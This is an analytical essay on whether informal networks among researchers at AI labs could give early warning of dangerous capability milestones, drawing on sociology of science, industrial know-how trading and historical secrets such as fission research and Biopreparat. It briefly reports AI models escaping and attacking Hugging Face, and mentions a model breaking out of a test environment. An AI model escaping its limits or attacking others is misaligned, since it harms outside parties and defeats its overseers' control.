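# Informal networks between AI labs as early warning of dangerous capabilities

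## What would an informal early warning between AI labs have to do?

A handful of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, build the most capable AI models. People in the field call these companies labs. The labs compete, but many of their researchers know one another as former colleagues, co-authors, housemates or friends. News of a dangerous new model might therefore pass from one lab to another by word of mouth before the lab that built it announces anything. Such news is an informal early warning if it arrives soon enough for someone to act on it.

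Informal warnings matter because outsiders cannot see the labs' best models. *AI employees sound alarm* (Mills 2026), a report published by the news site Axios on 24 November, cites more than two dozen sources familiar with internal debates at Anthropic and OpenAI. They say both labs have unreleased models far more powerful than any they have released, and that many employees no longer believe the labs can release these models safely. The sources are anonymous and give no measurements, so the size of the gap is hard to judge, but it seems safe to accept that there is one. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude, the lab's model, to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for more than 150 years.

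Mills also describes a debate over whether the labs should stop releasing their most advanced models and keep them for internal use. Up to now, outsiders have been able to test a model for themselves once it was released. If a lab never releases its best model, outsiders have to depend on what the lab reports or what its people let slip.

### What counts as a milestone

A dangerous capability milestone is the point at which testers first find a model able to cause or enable severe harm, for instance in biology, cyberattack or automated AI research. The labs have written down where they think such points lie, in public documents usually called safety frameworks. OpenAI's has two levels. Under the definitions in OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, a model with High capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm, while one with Critical capability could open routes that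 did not exist before. For cyberattack, one way to reach Critical is to find and build working "zero-day exploits of all severity levels" against many well-defended critical systems in real use, with no human stepping in. That definition comes from OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). (A zero-day exploit is an attack through a flaw that the software's makers do not yet know about.)

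Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July, sets a threshold for automating AI research. A model crosses it if it could "fully substitute for our entire set of Research Scientists and Research Engineers" at no more than five times the cost. Anthropic would also count the threshold as met if the pace of AI progress doubled and automated research plausibly explained much of the doubling. It concedes that this threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". In July it had to clarify that the threshold is not met if progress holds steady when it would have slowed sharply without AI help. If Anthropic itself has trouble deciding such cases, someone who hears about a model secondhand will sometimes misjudge them.

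The definition of a milestone uses the word "find" because a milestone is a judgement that people reach on a particular date, and the model may have had the capability for weeks before anyone ran the right test. For example, after several days of tests on its model Astra, OpenAI concluded on the night of 6 August 2026 that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability, and it published that conclusion the next day. It confirmed the finding on 1 September in *Path to Astra* (2026) and put the model on general release two days later, according to its *Safety overview* (2026).

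6 August is a more useful milestone than the stricter choice of 1 September, because from 6 August OpenAI acted as if the threshold might have been crossed. It tightened security around Astra and paused work that did not meet the new standard. Waiting for certainty would have left two days before release. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) builds in a similar margin by setting "alert thresholds" slightly below its critical capability levels, so that staff start a closer assessment before a model reaches those levels.

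A milestone differs from an incident, which is an event where an AI system does harm or exceeds the limits set for it. In July 2026, OpenAI models attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026), Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network argued that if an escape and an attack on another company did not count as Critical, OpenAI needed to explain how its threshold worked. Another view in the article was that the threshold might require a more severe vulnerability, such as one that gives control of a computer's operating system at the deepest level. Astra had no part in the attack, and OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) lists the incident and the Astra finding as separate developments.

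Wildeford has a point, since an incident can be good evidence that a lab has missed a milestone. But an incident of this sort has a victim outside the lab, who may well notice it. A milestone can consist of a few test scores on an internal page, and it might not affect anyone outside until much later. Informal ties would be most valuable for warning about such milestones.

Most gossip among researchers is probably about ordinary research progress instead, such as a training method that works or a model that is startlingly good at mathematics. The Riemann proof is an example. A rival can learn from it that Anthropic has a very strong reasoner, but can only guess that the model is also good at finding software flaws. Intelligence agencies have a method for keeping these kinds of news apart, and the Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* applies it to AI systems that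 escape human control. Analysts list in advance the behaviours that would signal trouble (indicators) and separately record documented cases of them (indications), with a scale of warning levels from 0 to 5. Somebody listening to a friend over dinner has no such list, and so may mistake "their new model is scary" for news of a milestone.

### Two kinds of channel

An informal channel is a personal tie through which people share work information without their employer's authorisation or any agreed procedure. For example, a tester at one lab might tell a former colleague, now at a rival, that last night's cyber results were far worse than anyone expected. A formal channel is a route for such information set up by contract, industry agreement or law. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) describes one such channel,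 an agreement through which six large AI companies share information on "capabilities of concern".

A channel between labs is formal if the labs have authorised it, and informal otherwise. For example, weekly phone calls between two heads of safety who are old friends are a formal channel if their employers have agreed to the calls and to what they may cover.

### Four steps

For an informal warning to work, four things have to happen in order:

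1. Someone sees the result and understands what it means.
2. That person tells someone outside the lab.
3. The content survives being retold.
4. It reaches a person who is able and willing to act on it.

The first step depends on how widely a lab shares its findings internally. Anthropic promises to give its unredacted risk reports to at least 200 employees. Until July 2026 it had promised them to all staff with regular clearance, who now receive a version with minimal redactions. The lab said it needed more compartmentalisation (limiting knowledge of a project to the people who need it for their work) as it grows. Two hundred is still a lot of people, but the reports come out every three to six months, and the testers know about the findings before the other employees who receive them.

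Other employees may notice that something has happened without knowing what. After the Hugging Face attack and the Astra finding, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning, a main stage of training, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Many Astra jobs were still on hold in mid-August. A researcher whose job has just stopped could accurately report the pause but give the wrong reason for it.

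A warning can also become less accurate as people repeat it. OpenAI's finding on 6 August was that it "cannot rule out" a Critical capability. By the second telling, that could easily have become "Astra is Critical", and by the third, a false claim that Astra had attacked Hugging Face. The first claim happened to come true within a month, but the second would have sent a listener looking for the wrong problem.

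Because every step has to succeed, the chances multiply. Suppose, for illustration, that each step has a 70% chance of success if the earlier ones succeeded. A single four-step chain then delivers a warning with probability 0.7⁴, or about 24%. More chains help. If five employees have all seen the result and each has a friend outside, each chain has three steps left and a 0.7³ (about 34%) chance of success. The chance that at least one gets through is 1 − (1 − 0.343)⁵, or about 88%. But all five chains depend on the same first step, seeing the result. If the lab keeps the result from one employee, it probably keeps it from all of them, and if so the overall chance is 0.7 × 0.88, or about 61%. Adding more chains from the same lab can't raise that above 70%. People in real chains also share reasons to stay silent, such as the same contract or the same fear of dismissal, so treating the chains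 as independent overstates the chance of a warning.

### Five criteria

The same five measures can apply to both a friend's tip and a legal reporting duty. The hit rate is how often a warning arrives when a lab has reached a milestone, and the false alarm rate is how often one arrives when the lab has not. Neither rate means much alone, because a person who announces every month that some lab has reached a milestone will never miss one, but their warnings won't help anyone tell when a lab really has.

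The hit rate is also hard to measure, because no count includes the milestones that a lab conceals and nobody leaks. Any list of known cases will therefore make informal warning look better than it is.

Lead time is the time between a warning's arrival and the point when it is too late to act. That point depends on the harm. If the worry was that criminals would use Astra, the deadline was its release on 3 September, and someone who heard on 7 August had 27 days. A rumour that took two weeks to arrive would have left 13 days. If the worry was that someone might steal the model, or that it might break out of a test, the danger began while Astra was still in development, and the lead time could have been zero. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* accounts for this by requiring safeguards during development for a model that reaches Critical, whatever the plans for release.

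An informal warning is also only useful if it arrives before the official one. With Astra, OpenAI went public within a day of reaching its conclusion, so a friend there could have given warning at most a few days earlier, during testing. Anthropic's policy leaves more time. The lab has 30 days to publish an analysis after deciding that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks than any it has publicly analysed, whether from automated research or from the model acting against its developers' intentions. The 30-day rule does not cover a model that is only used internally and whose new danger lies in biology, so an informal warning about such a model might come well before any public document.

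Accuracy of content measures whether the warning names the right lab, model and type of danger, and whether it distinguishes a suspicion from a finding. A warning can count as a hit and still do badly on this measure. For example, "OpenAI has something dangerous", heard on 7 August, would have been true but given a rival's security team almost no idea what to check.

The last criterion is what the recipient does because of the warning. Even a prompt and accurate warning makes matters worse if it leads a rival lab to cut its safety testing short. Whether a warning meets this criterion depends heavily on who receives it.

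### Who might receive a warning, and what they could do

A rival lab's safety team is the most natural recipient of a warning, since its members are the most likely to have friends on the other lab's safety team. They can run the same kind of test on their own models, which may be only months behind, and check whether their isolated test environments would contain a model with the reported capability. These steps take fairly little effort and are easy to undo, so a rather weak rumour can justify them. The team cannot make the other lab stop, and it may not be able to make its own lab stop either.

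Executives who receive a warning can delay a training run or a release, or phone their counterpart at the other lab to ask about it. They can also decide to speed up, and Anthropic's policy shows how a warning might push them that way. Anthropic commits to delay as needed if it has, or is about to have, a model past its AI research threshold and has "clear evidence that no other competitor will soon develop such a model". The delay would last until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. A credible rumour that a rival is close would undo the second condition, and the commitment would lapse. Anthropic adds that it may hold back in other circumstances too, and it separately commits to match its competitors' safety measures when it has strong evidence that all those at or near the threshold have strong ones. But news of a rival's capability, without news of its safeguards,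 could still release a cautious lab from its commitment to delay.

A government can do things that no competitor can, such as test the model with its own specialists or, where the law allows, demand records. Labs already expect to involve governments in some cases. OpenAI said in August that it would work with government agencies to test Astra, and Google aims to inform the authorities if a model reaches a critical level and poses an "unmitigated and material risk to overall public safety". But an official who has only a second-hand remark would probably need a named witness or a document before acting on it.

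Journalists can collect accounts from people who do not know one another, which helps correct errors introduced by retelling, and they can press a lab to respond in public. They cannot test a model or halt a training run. Their reporting also takes time, which leaves less time to act on the warning. Once they publish, every rival lab sees the warning at the same time, including those most likely to treat it as a reason to hurry.

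## How does unpublished news travel among scientists and engineers?

In the 1960s, sociologists began to map how scientists hear of one another's unpublished results, and an economist later did similar work on engineers at competing firms. This research bears on who is likely to hear unpublished news and what someone will or won't tell a friend who works for a rival, though none of it was about warnings.

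### Invisible colleges

An invisible college is a group of researchers in one specialty who exchange results in person before publication. The chemist Robert Boyle used the term in the seventeenth century, and the historian of science Derek de Solla Price revived it in 1963. In their foreword to Price's *Little Science, Big Science ... and Beyond*, Robert Merton and Eugene Garfield explain that Price meant groups small enough for personal relationships to hold them together. Harvey's *Social Research Glossary* (2012) puts Price's upper limit at about a hundred members.

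Price thought these groups formed because science had grown too big for anyone to keep up with by reading. Members sent one another drafts, and sometimes word of results they expected to get soon. They also kept visiting the same research centres and summer schools, so within a few years most of the leading people in a specialty had worked together.

The people who test AI models for dangerous capabilities at the leading labs may well be few enough to form such a group. But Price's scientists had a good reason to share results early, since it earned them their peers' respect, whereas a tester who tells a friend about a secret result from work gets no public credit for it.

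Price left open how many members of a specialty these groups reach. The sociologist Diana Crane studied this among 102 authors in mathematics and 221 in rural sociology, where the research was on how farmers take up new methods. She asked them about their ties to other scientists and recorded the answers in a table with a row and a column for each person. She entered a 1 where the scientist in the row had named the scientist in the column. Multiplying the table by itself shows the two-step links, such as the one from Ann to Carol if Ann named Bob and Bob named Carol. Multiplying again shows the three-step links, and so on.

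*Diana Crane* (2011), a summary on the Science and Society blog, describes how Crane grouped the rural sociologists. Eight had published more than ten papers in the area, 11 had published between four and ten, and 33 had published fewer than four but were still active. The other 95 had left the area, most of them after only a few papers. The eight most productive scientists were at the centre of the network. They had collaborated with many of the others and supervised many of their theses. Crane reported in 1969 that a tie to even one highly productive scientist brought a less productive one into a large network of influence and communication.

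Susan Crawford's *Informal communication among scientists in sleep research* (1971) describes a network that included 73% of the scientists in the field. News that reached its core group could get to 95% of the network through at most one intermediary. That is about 69% of all sleep researchers (0.95 × 0.73).

However, Crawford's figure describes who could hear news through the ties that existed, not how often they would hear it. If each person passed news to a given contact 70% of the time, a scientist who depended on a single route through one intermediary would hear it only 49% of the time. About 27% of the field was also outside the network.

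These networks also depend on a few people. The University of Michigan's *Six (or fewer) degrees of science* describes a network in which the physicist Mark Newman linked scientists in biomedicine, physics and mathematics who had written a paper together within a five-year period. A few extremely well-connected scientists acted as brokers between the rest. Thomas Allen found something similar among engineers inside companies. A few engineers, whom he called "technological gatekeepers", keep up with the outside world, and their colleagues go to them for news of it.

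Brokers make a network fast but fragile. Suppose twenty people at rival labs would all hear about a dangerous model from the same well-connected researcher. If that researcher decides to keep quiet, or joins a project with stricter secrecy, all twenty lose their source. If the researcher does talk, the twenty may compare notes and mistake their shared source for twenty independent ones.

Crane's *How Scientists Communicate* (1989) calls her model "highly speculative" and the data behind it very limited, though she thought later studies had mostly supported it. One test, on 62 prolific education researchers, gave the idea no robust support. Crane also recalls that the early studies focused much more on how scientists communicated than on what they told one another. This matters a lot for early warning, because a network that is good at passing on methods and conference gossip may still fail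 to pass on a result that its members have been told to keep secret.

### Close friends or acquaintances?

A warning between labs has to cross from one group of colleagues to another. Sociologists argue that acquaintances, or weak ties, are better at carrying news between groups than close friends are. The stronger the tie between two people, the more their circles of friends overlap, so close friends tend to hear the same news. An acquaintance is more likely to move in a different circle and know something new. This fits Crane's picture of science, in which, as Harvey recounts, strong ties held each invisible college together and weak ties connected it to other fields.

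In 2022, Karthik Rajkumar and colleagues reported the largest test of the theory, a set of experiments on how contact suggestions on the networking site LinkedIn affected job moves. Over five years, the experiments randomly varied how many weak ties the suggestions produced for more than 20 million people, who formed about 2 billion new ties and started 600,000 new jobs. Because the variation was random, the researchers could separate the effect of the ties from the traits of people who tend to have many acquaintances. Weaker ties led to more job moves, but only up to a point. When the researchers measured a tie's strength by the number of contacts two people shared, moderately weak ties helped most.

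These experiments measured job moves. Employers want news of a vacancy to spread, so people can mention one to an acquaintance without risk. But someone who reveals that their lab's new model can break into well-defended computer systems may be risking their career, and will probably want to tell someone they trust. So an informal warning requires a tie to someone outside the lab that is close enough for trust.

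Close friends mostly share a circle, so close friendships that link separate circles are rare if the theory is right. But they arise when people who worked together end up at different companies, because the friendship stays strong for a while after they stop hearing the same news at work. Former colleagues are therefore better placed to pass on a warning than current teammates or people who met once at a conference.

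### Why engineers help their rivals

University scientists are supposed to share their results eventually, and although engineers at competing firms have no such duty, many of them help each other. Eric von Hippel's *Cooperation Between Rivals* (1988) calls this informal know-how trading. An engineer with a problem phones an engineer at a rival firm, gets technical help, and owes a favour in return.

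Von Hippel studied American steel minimills, which melt scrap in electric furnaces instead of making steel from ore. About 40 companies ran such mills at the time. He chose the four largest and six others at random, then added an eleventh, Quanex, because people at other firms told him it behaved differently. He interviewed managers at each firm, mostly by phone. The original ten firms all said they routinely traded proprietary know-how, sometimes with direct rivals. Some firms even trained a competitor's workers for free or sent their own people to help set up unfamiliar equipment.

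Quanex refused to trade know-how or allow plant visits. It said it had nothing to learn from the minimills, though some of them disagreed, and that its real competitors were specialty steel makers, among whom secrecy was normal. In von Hippel's preliminary interviews in other industries, trading seemed to be widespread in aerospace and rare or absent among makers of powdered metals. So one industry's habits are a poor guide to another's, even when the two are closely related.

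Von Hippel couldn't check what the managers said about their own trading, although accounts from different firms agreed closely. A bigger problem with using minimills as a model for AI labs is that top management generally knew about the trading, approved of it and set general guidelines, so an engineer who helped a rival was usually doing what the boss would have wanted. Trading was more secretive in some of the other industries, and managers there may not have approved, but von Hippel's detailed evidence comes from minimills. We can learn little from it about how often people share information that their employer has forbidden them to share.

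### When it pays to tell

Von Hippel explains the trading with a game between two firms. Each firm starts with one piece of know-how that the other lacks. Let R be what a firm earns from a piece of know-how when its rival has it too, and let ΔR be the extra it earns as long as the rival doesn't. A firm that keeps its own secret and learns nothing new earns R + ΔR. If both firms tell, each loses its ΔR but gains a second piece of know-how, so each earns 2R. The table gives all four outcomes, with invented numbers for a minor secret and a major one.

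| What happens | Payoff to the firm | Minor secret (R = 10, ΔR = 3) | Major secret (R = 10, ΔR = 15) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both firms tell | 2R | 20 | 20 |
| Neither firm tells | R + ΔR | 13 | 25 |
| Only the rival tells | 2R + ΔR | 23 | 35 |
| Only this firm tells | R | 10 | 10 |

With the minor secret, both firms do better by trading (20 each) than by keeping quiet (13 each). But a firm does best by taking the rival's help and giving none, which earns it 23 and leaves the rival with 10. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side is tempted to cheat although both would be better off cooperating. Taking turns at cheating doesn't help, since it earns each firm an average of only 16.5. With the major secret the dilemma disappears, because both firms earn more by keeping quiet (25 each) than by trading (20 each). Trading can be worthwhile only if the know-how is worth more as a shared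 tool (R) than as an exclusive advantage (ΔR).

Even a minor secret is only worth trading if the firms expect to deal with each other again. In a standard repeated-game model, a firm that has been cheated never trades with the cheat again, and δ is the probability of another round. Cheating gains ΔR once and then loses R − ΔR in every later round, of which there will be δ/(1 − δ) on average. Honest trading is therefore the better choice if δ is at least ΔR/R. For the minor secret, ΔR/R is 3/10, so a 30% chance of another round is enough. If ΔR were 9, the chance would have to be at least 90%.

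The aerospace engineers whom von Hippel and his students interviewed behaved much as this predicts. They normally traded know-how freely, but when their firms were about to compete for an important government contract, they stopped sharing anything that might affect who won. They resumed sharing after the award. Keeping the same know-how exclusive was worth more just before a competition because rivals no longer had time to work it out independently.

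Later survey work in the American specialty steel and minimill industry also supports the idea that employees trade information in line with their firms' economic interests. People seem to trade selectively even without a profit motive. Von Hippel cites research by Harry Collins on university and government laboratories that were building a type of laser. These laboratories also chose carefully whom to tell, and nearly all preferred people who had something to give back.

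If AI researchers behave like aerospace engineers, they will talk most freely when little is at stake and go quiet when their lab is about to pull ahead. A lab that has just reached a dangerous capability milestone is often in that position, which makes informal networks less reliable for early warning. If its researchers believe that the next model could decide the race, they also may not expect anyone to have a later chance to return the favour of sharing information.

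### What a warning gives away

Rivals that trade know-how may also warn each other about safety hazards. Von Hippel mentions in passing that they may gain from doing so, and gives the example of chemical companies sharing what they know about dioxin, a toxic by-product. If one company poisons a town, its competitors can expect angrier customers and stricter rules too.

News of a dangerous AI model contains up to three things that a rival might want to know. The first is the hazard, such as a model finding a way out of a test environment that its testers thought was secure. The second is the method the lab used to train a model that could do this. The third is the lead, meaning the fact that the lab has such a model and how far ahead it is. A lab has good reason to share the hazard but strong reasons to keep the method and the lead secret.

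Suppose, to use made-up numbers, that a serious accident at a rival would do a lab 100 units of harm through new restrictions and lost public trust, and that a warning from the lab would make the accident 5 percentage points less likely. The warning is then worth 5 units to the lab, plus perhaps 1 for a favour in return. The lab gains by sharing a tip about a hole in a common type of test environment if that gives away only 2 units of advantage, but loses by sharing news that its model can now replace a team of researchers if that gives away 20.

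Unfortunately, a warning about a milestone usually reveals a lab's progress. A friend can say "check your sandboxes" without revealing much about their employer's work. It is much harder to say that a model has crossed a threshold for automated AI research without giving away the lab's lead, because the lead consists of that capability. I expect informal ties to be better at passing on safety tips than at revealing milestones.

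OpenAI's handling of Astra complicates this account. The lab published its finding within a day, telling every rival about its lead without asking for anything in return. Publishing may have had benefits that the calculations above leave out, such as the trust of governments and customers, but OpenAI could have gained those without publishing the method.

The sums also leave out the harm an accident would do to everyone else. If that harm came to 10,000 units, the same warning would be worth 500 units to the world, but a lab that considered only its own interests would still keep quiet. An individual researcher may weigh the harm differently. Von Hippel notes that an engineer's interests can differ from the firm's, but he also expects engineers to protect vital secrets, because nobody wants to hire someone who betrays an employer. Informal warning of a milestone therefore depends on people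 who care enough about the wider harm to act against their lab's interests, and perhaps their own. The trading model doesn't estimate how many such people there are.

Trading also limits who hears the news. The minimills offered valuable know-how only to firms that could repay them in kind. A safety tester at another leading lab can repay a warning with one of their own, but a government official or a journalist usually can't. News can still reach them indirectly. Some minimill managers avoided telling direct rivals anything, but knew they couldn't control what the firms they did tell would pass on.

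### Secrecy, and the news that never arrived

Academic scientists also become more guarded when they compete. John Walsh and Wei Hong compared surveys of scientists from 1966 and 1998, and reported in 2003 that secrecy had increased along with competition. The surveys can't show that competition was the cause, because universities changed in many other ways over those decades, including in their ties to industry. But the finding fits what the aerospace engineers said, and it suggests that the open habits of Price's invisible colleges may not carry over to a field with far more money at stake.

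Bessen and Nuvolari observe that most past episodes of open sharing between firms were also limited in time and geography, even though they led to major improvements in steam engines, textile machinery and iron-making. In one of the best-known examples, the economic historian Robert Allen found that iron firms in England's Cleveland district published details of their furnaces' height and blast temperature between 1850 and 1875. Von Hippel suspects that the same firms held back whatever was still valuable, or published it only once it was no longer secret, and points out that it would be hard to tell from written records.

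The same difficulty affects nearly all of this research. Thomas Allen and colleagues asked 102 Irish, Spanish and Mexican firms about their most significant recent change in product or process. About 23% of the important information behind those changes came from personal contact with apparent competitors. That is a large share, but only of the information that reached the firms. They couldn't list the useful things that their competitors knew and never mentioned. The figure would be 23% whether the firms had learned most of what their competitors knew or a thousandth of it.

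Measuring how often important unpublished news reaches outsiders would require a different kind of study. Researchers would have to list the important unpublished results inside a set of firms on a given date, then find out which of them outsiders already knew about, and how accurately. Crane and Crawford mapped ties, and von Hippel asked about trades that had taken place, so none of them could say how often important news failed to travel. According to von Hippel, the economist Edwin Mansfield found that proprietary industrial information generally passes quickly to other firms. But "quickly" in manufacturing can still be too slow for a warning with a lead time of a few weeks.

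One minimill in von Hippel's sample had worked out how to roll a steel shape that no other minimill could make, and earned an extra $140 a ton from it. Although the firm was generally open with its competitors and the innovation was minor, the secret lasted several years, until some of the firm's production staff explained it to a competitor at a trade association meeting.

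## When have secret breakthroughs become known, and to whom?

Some secrets are much larger than a way of rolling steel, and historians know more about them because governments have opened their archives and the people involved have talked. The table compares seven. Los Alamos was the American laboratory that designed the atomic bomb, Biopreparat was a Soviet organisation that developed biological weapons behind a civilian front, and GCHQ is Britain's signals intelligence agency.

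| Secret | How many knew | How long it held | Who found out first | Route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American fission research, from 1940 | Perhaps a few dozen physicists at first | About two years | Soviet scientists, who learned only that there was something to hide | Missing journal articles |
| Bomb design at Los Alamos, 1944–45 | A minority of several thousand staff | Months | Soviet intelligence | Spies on the staff |
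| Weakness of the German bomb effort, from 1942 | Dozens of scientists and officials | Over two years | An Allied scientific mission | Captured papers |
| Biopreparat, from the early 1970s | Some of about 30,000 staff | About 15 years | British intelligence | A defector |
| Cause of the Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak, 1979 | Unknown | Six months until the first rumours, 13 years until Russia admitted it | Émigré newspaper, US intelligence | Émigrés |
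| Public-key encryption at GCHQ, from 1970 | A small group | Six years until rediscovery, 27 until disclosure | Academic cryptographers | Rediscovery |
| Differential cryptanalysis at IBM and the US National Security Agency (NSA), by 1974 | A small group | About 16 years until rediscovery, 20 until disclosure | Academic cryptographers | Rediscovery |

The second column is the least reliable because records usually give the total staff of a secret project, most of whom knew only their own part of it. Of the routes in the last column, only the émigrés' looks much like one friend telling another, but friendship mattered in several of the other cases too.

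### Szilard's telegram

In 1935 the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard proposed that scientists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries should share dangerous nuclear results privately instead of publishing them. Leading British physicists found secrecy alien. Szilard tried again in early 1939, after chemists in Berlin had split the uranium nucleus. If each split released more than one neutron, and those neutrons split more nuclei, a chain reaction could follow, and perhaps a bomb could be built. Weart, in *Scientists with a secret* (1976), pieced together what happened next from letters, cables and interviews.

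In late January a secretary at Columbia University in New York opened a telegram by mistake. It came from Hans Halban, a physicist in Paris, and as Szilard remembered it, it read "Joliot's experiments secret". Szilard concluded that Halban's colleague Frédéric Joliot was working on fission. He was right, but Joliot had only just started, after the telegram's intended recipient had left Paris. Nobody knows what the telegram was really about. A count of successful rumours would include this one, although the telegram may have had nothing to do with fission.

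Szilard wrote to Joliot on 2 February that physicists might need to stop publishing, and promised to send a cable if his colleagues agreed on this. Two days later Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia, wrote to Joliot that he was working on fission, but didn't mention secrecy. No cable came for weeks, so the French published their finding that fission releases neutrons.

By then Fermi had reluctantly agreed to delay Columbia's own papers. Szilard and his friend Victor Weisskopf, who was also a close friend of Halban, drafted a telegram to Halban asking Joliot to hold back too, and Weisskopf signed it. Physicists in Britain and a group in Washington had promised their support. But in early April Joliot refused. He believed in open science, thought a bomb was many years away, and expected others to publish first, which could cost his team the money it needed to develop nuclear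 power. He had also read a press release that wrongly credited the Washington group with his team's result, so the secret seemed to be out already.

The message reached Paris quickly and intact because Weisskopf and Halban were friends. But the French thought the scheme came from two refugees on the edge of Columbia's physics department, and Weart suggests they might have taken it more seriously from Fermi or another leading scientist. A friend's support for a warning may not be enough if the recipient's boss wants to hear from someone with authority.

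On 22 April Joliot's team published an estimate of three to four neutrons per fission (the true figure is about 2.5). Scientists in Britain and Germany soon alerted their governments, and officially supported research followed in both countries.

### What silence gave away

American physicists managed to stop publishing a year later, without government involvement. In June 1940 Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, persuaded journal editors to send papers on fission to a committee before printing them. The committee passed sensitive papers only to a limited number of researchers. Breit promised that authors would eventually get credit, with the original date, which dealt with one of Joliot's worries.

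The secrecy seems to have mattered. That spring Fermi had agreed, under protest, to withhold a measurement showing that carbon absorbs very few neutrons and so would work well in a reactor. German scientists measured carbon themselves, got the wrong answer, and turned to deuterium, a rare form of hydrogen, which they never had enough of. Weart thinks publishing Fermi's figure might have changed the course of the war. After the war, *Physical Review* printed many of the papers that physicists had held back, including those on the discovery of plutonium (APS News, 2024).

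But the missing papers were themselves a clue. In 1942, Georgy Flerov, a Soviet physicist serving in the Red Army, noticed that articles on nuclear topics had disappeared from recent foreign journals. According to Scientific Russia's *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров*, he concluded that Western scientists were working on a bomb and wrote to Stalin, urging him to build one too. Another clue for Flerov was that no American had responded to a discovery he had helped make, that uranium sometimes splits without being hit by a neutron. JF Ptak Science Books, a bookseller's blog, quotes the physicist Herbert York on a Soviet colleague's recollection that this silence helped convince the Soviets that the Americans were building a bomb.

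These popular, second-hand accounts may give Flerov too much credit. Soviet intelligence had a report on British bomb research by late 1941, so his letter may have confirmed what some people in Moscow already suspected.

His reasoning was still sound, because he knew how much nuclear physics the journals normally carried. If papers on a subject appear at random, at an average of two a month, the chance of seeing none for three months is e⁻⁶, or about 0.25%. If the average is one paper every three months, the chance is e⁻¹, or about 37%, so the gap means very little. Even an improbable gap can have an innocent explanation, such as physicists leaving their usual research to work on radar.

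Silence also reveals little about what people are hiding. Flerov could infer that a secret project existed, but not that carbon worked in a reactor or that plutonium could fuel a bomb. AI labs already publish few details of how they build their best models, so a rival would learn almost nothing from one more unpublished result.

### A warning from Berlin

A year before Flerov wrote to Stalin, a warning about a German bomb reached America by word of mouth. It came from Fritz Houtermans, a physicist in Berlin who had recently come out of a Gestapo prison and who wrote a report that year on how to make plutonium. He had Fritz Reiche, a Jewish physicist about to leave for the United States, memorise the message. Houtermans warned that the German government was serious about atomic bombs and that scientists in America should hurry. He said that Werner Heisenberg, Germany's leading theoretical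 physicist, was among those trying to slow the work, but that they couldn't hold out against the regime for much longer. *Fritz Reiche and the Emergency Committee in Aid of Displaced Foreign Scholars* (Bederson, 2005) retells the story from a book by Thomas Powers.

Reiche left Berlin in March 1941 and repeated the message in Princeton to a highly qualified group that included Eugene Wigner, Wolfgang Pauli, John von Neumann and Hans Bethe. Yet Powers concluded that it seems to have had no significant effect on their thinking. Reiche's son later credited the message with influencing Einstein's letter to President Roosevelt, but Bederson points out that Einstein signed that letter in August 1939, almost two years before Reiche arrived.

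The response may have been weak partly because the message mostly confirmed what its audience already feared. It also contained no measurement or date that anyone could check, and its most urgent part turned out to be wrong. Gottstein, a German physicist, argues that Germany gave up on building a bomb because it would have been too expensive and too slow to help win the war, not because of moral scruples or sabotage. Historians still dispute Heisenberg's motives, but Germany never came close to a bomb. Houtermans may have been sincere. He knew that research was going on and that the regime was ruthless, but he couldn't know what officials would decide a year later.

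The Allies continued to fear a German bomb long after Germany had stopped trying to build one. According to The New York Review of Books, they had good reasons, including the discovery of fission in Germany and signs of German interest in heavy water, which is used in reactors. They sent a scientific mission called Alsos into Europe behind their advancing armies to investigate. Its chief scientist, Samuel Goudsmit, was not a nuclear physicist and had no first-hand knowledge of the American project, so he could have revealed little if the Germans had captured him. In November 1944 he found papers in Strasbourg showing that Germany was nowhere near a bomb. The false alarm had lasted more than two years, until the Allies gained access to German files.

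The Germans were just as ignorant of the Allied bomb. After the war the British held ten German scientists at Farm Hall, a country house with hidden microphones. *What Did the Nazis Know about the Manhattan Project* (2013), by the historian Alex Wellerstein, describes their incredulity at the news of Hiroshima. Heisenberg asked whether the announcement had mentioned uranium. When the others told him it hadn't, he decided that the bomb had nothing to do with atoms. Wellerstein cautions that the scientists may have known about the microphones, so some of this could have been an act. But if their surprise was real, they had learned nothing about the bomb from their old friends who had joined the American project. War had cut most of those ties, and the physicists on each side had strong reasons to keep quiet.

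### Spies at Los Alamos

Soviet intelligence did far better because it had people inside the project. The best placed were Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist who came to Los Alamos with the British team, and Theodore Hall, a 19-year-old American. Hall made contact with the Soviets in the autumn of 1944 with the help of Saville Sax, his college roommate. That October, the head of Soviet state security wrote that his agency was still collecting more detailed information on uranium work abroad (Merkulov, 1944, *Letter from Boris Merkulov to Lavrenty Beria*). In June 1945, a few weeks before the first test, Fuchs gave a courier a description of the plutonium bomb. Harry Truman had learned the project's purpose only that April, when he became president.

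The case of Hall's roommate shows that a spy can use an ordinary friendship, but this channel worked mostly because of the intelligence service. The service supplied couriers, asked follow-up questions, could compare sources, and passed the results to physicists who could use them. Two friends at rival labs have none of this support. The channel also served only the Soviet government, which used the information to build its own bomb and warned nobody. The public learned of Fuchs's spying only in 1950.

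### Anthrax at Sverdlovsk

The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons and then greatly expanded its work on them. Soon afterwards it set up Biopreparat, which ostensibly made vaccines and medicines. Ken Alibek, who became Biopreparat's deputy director, later said it had employed about 30,000 people. *U.S. Intelligence on the Deadliest Modern Outbreak* (Wampler and Blanton, 2001) gives an estimate that one plant in Kazakhstan could have produced 300 tons of anthrax spores in 220 days.

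Biopreparat's cover held until October 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of its institutes in Leningrad, defected to Britain during a trip to France. American officials had accused the Soviets of cheating for years, but Wampler and Blanton judge that the accusations understated the problem. Britain and the United States first raised the matter with Moscow in private, and the public learned most of the details years later, many of them from Alibek, who defected in 1992. AI labs have far less power over their employees than the Soviet state had over Biopreparat's, who couldn't simply resign and join a rival. But the case shows that a secret programme can employ tens of thousands of people if few of them see all of it.

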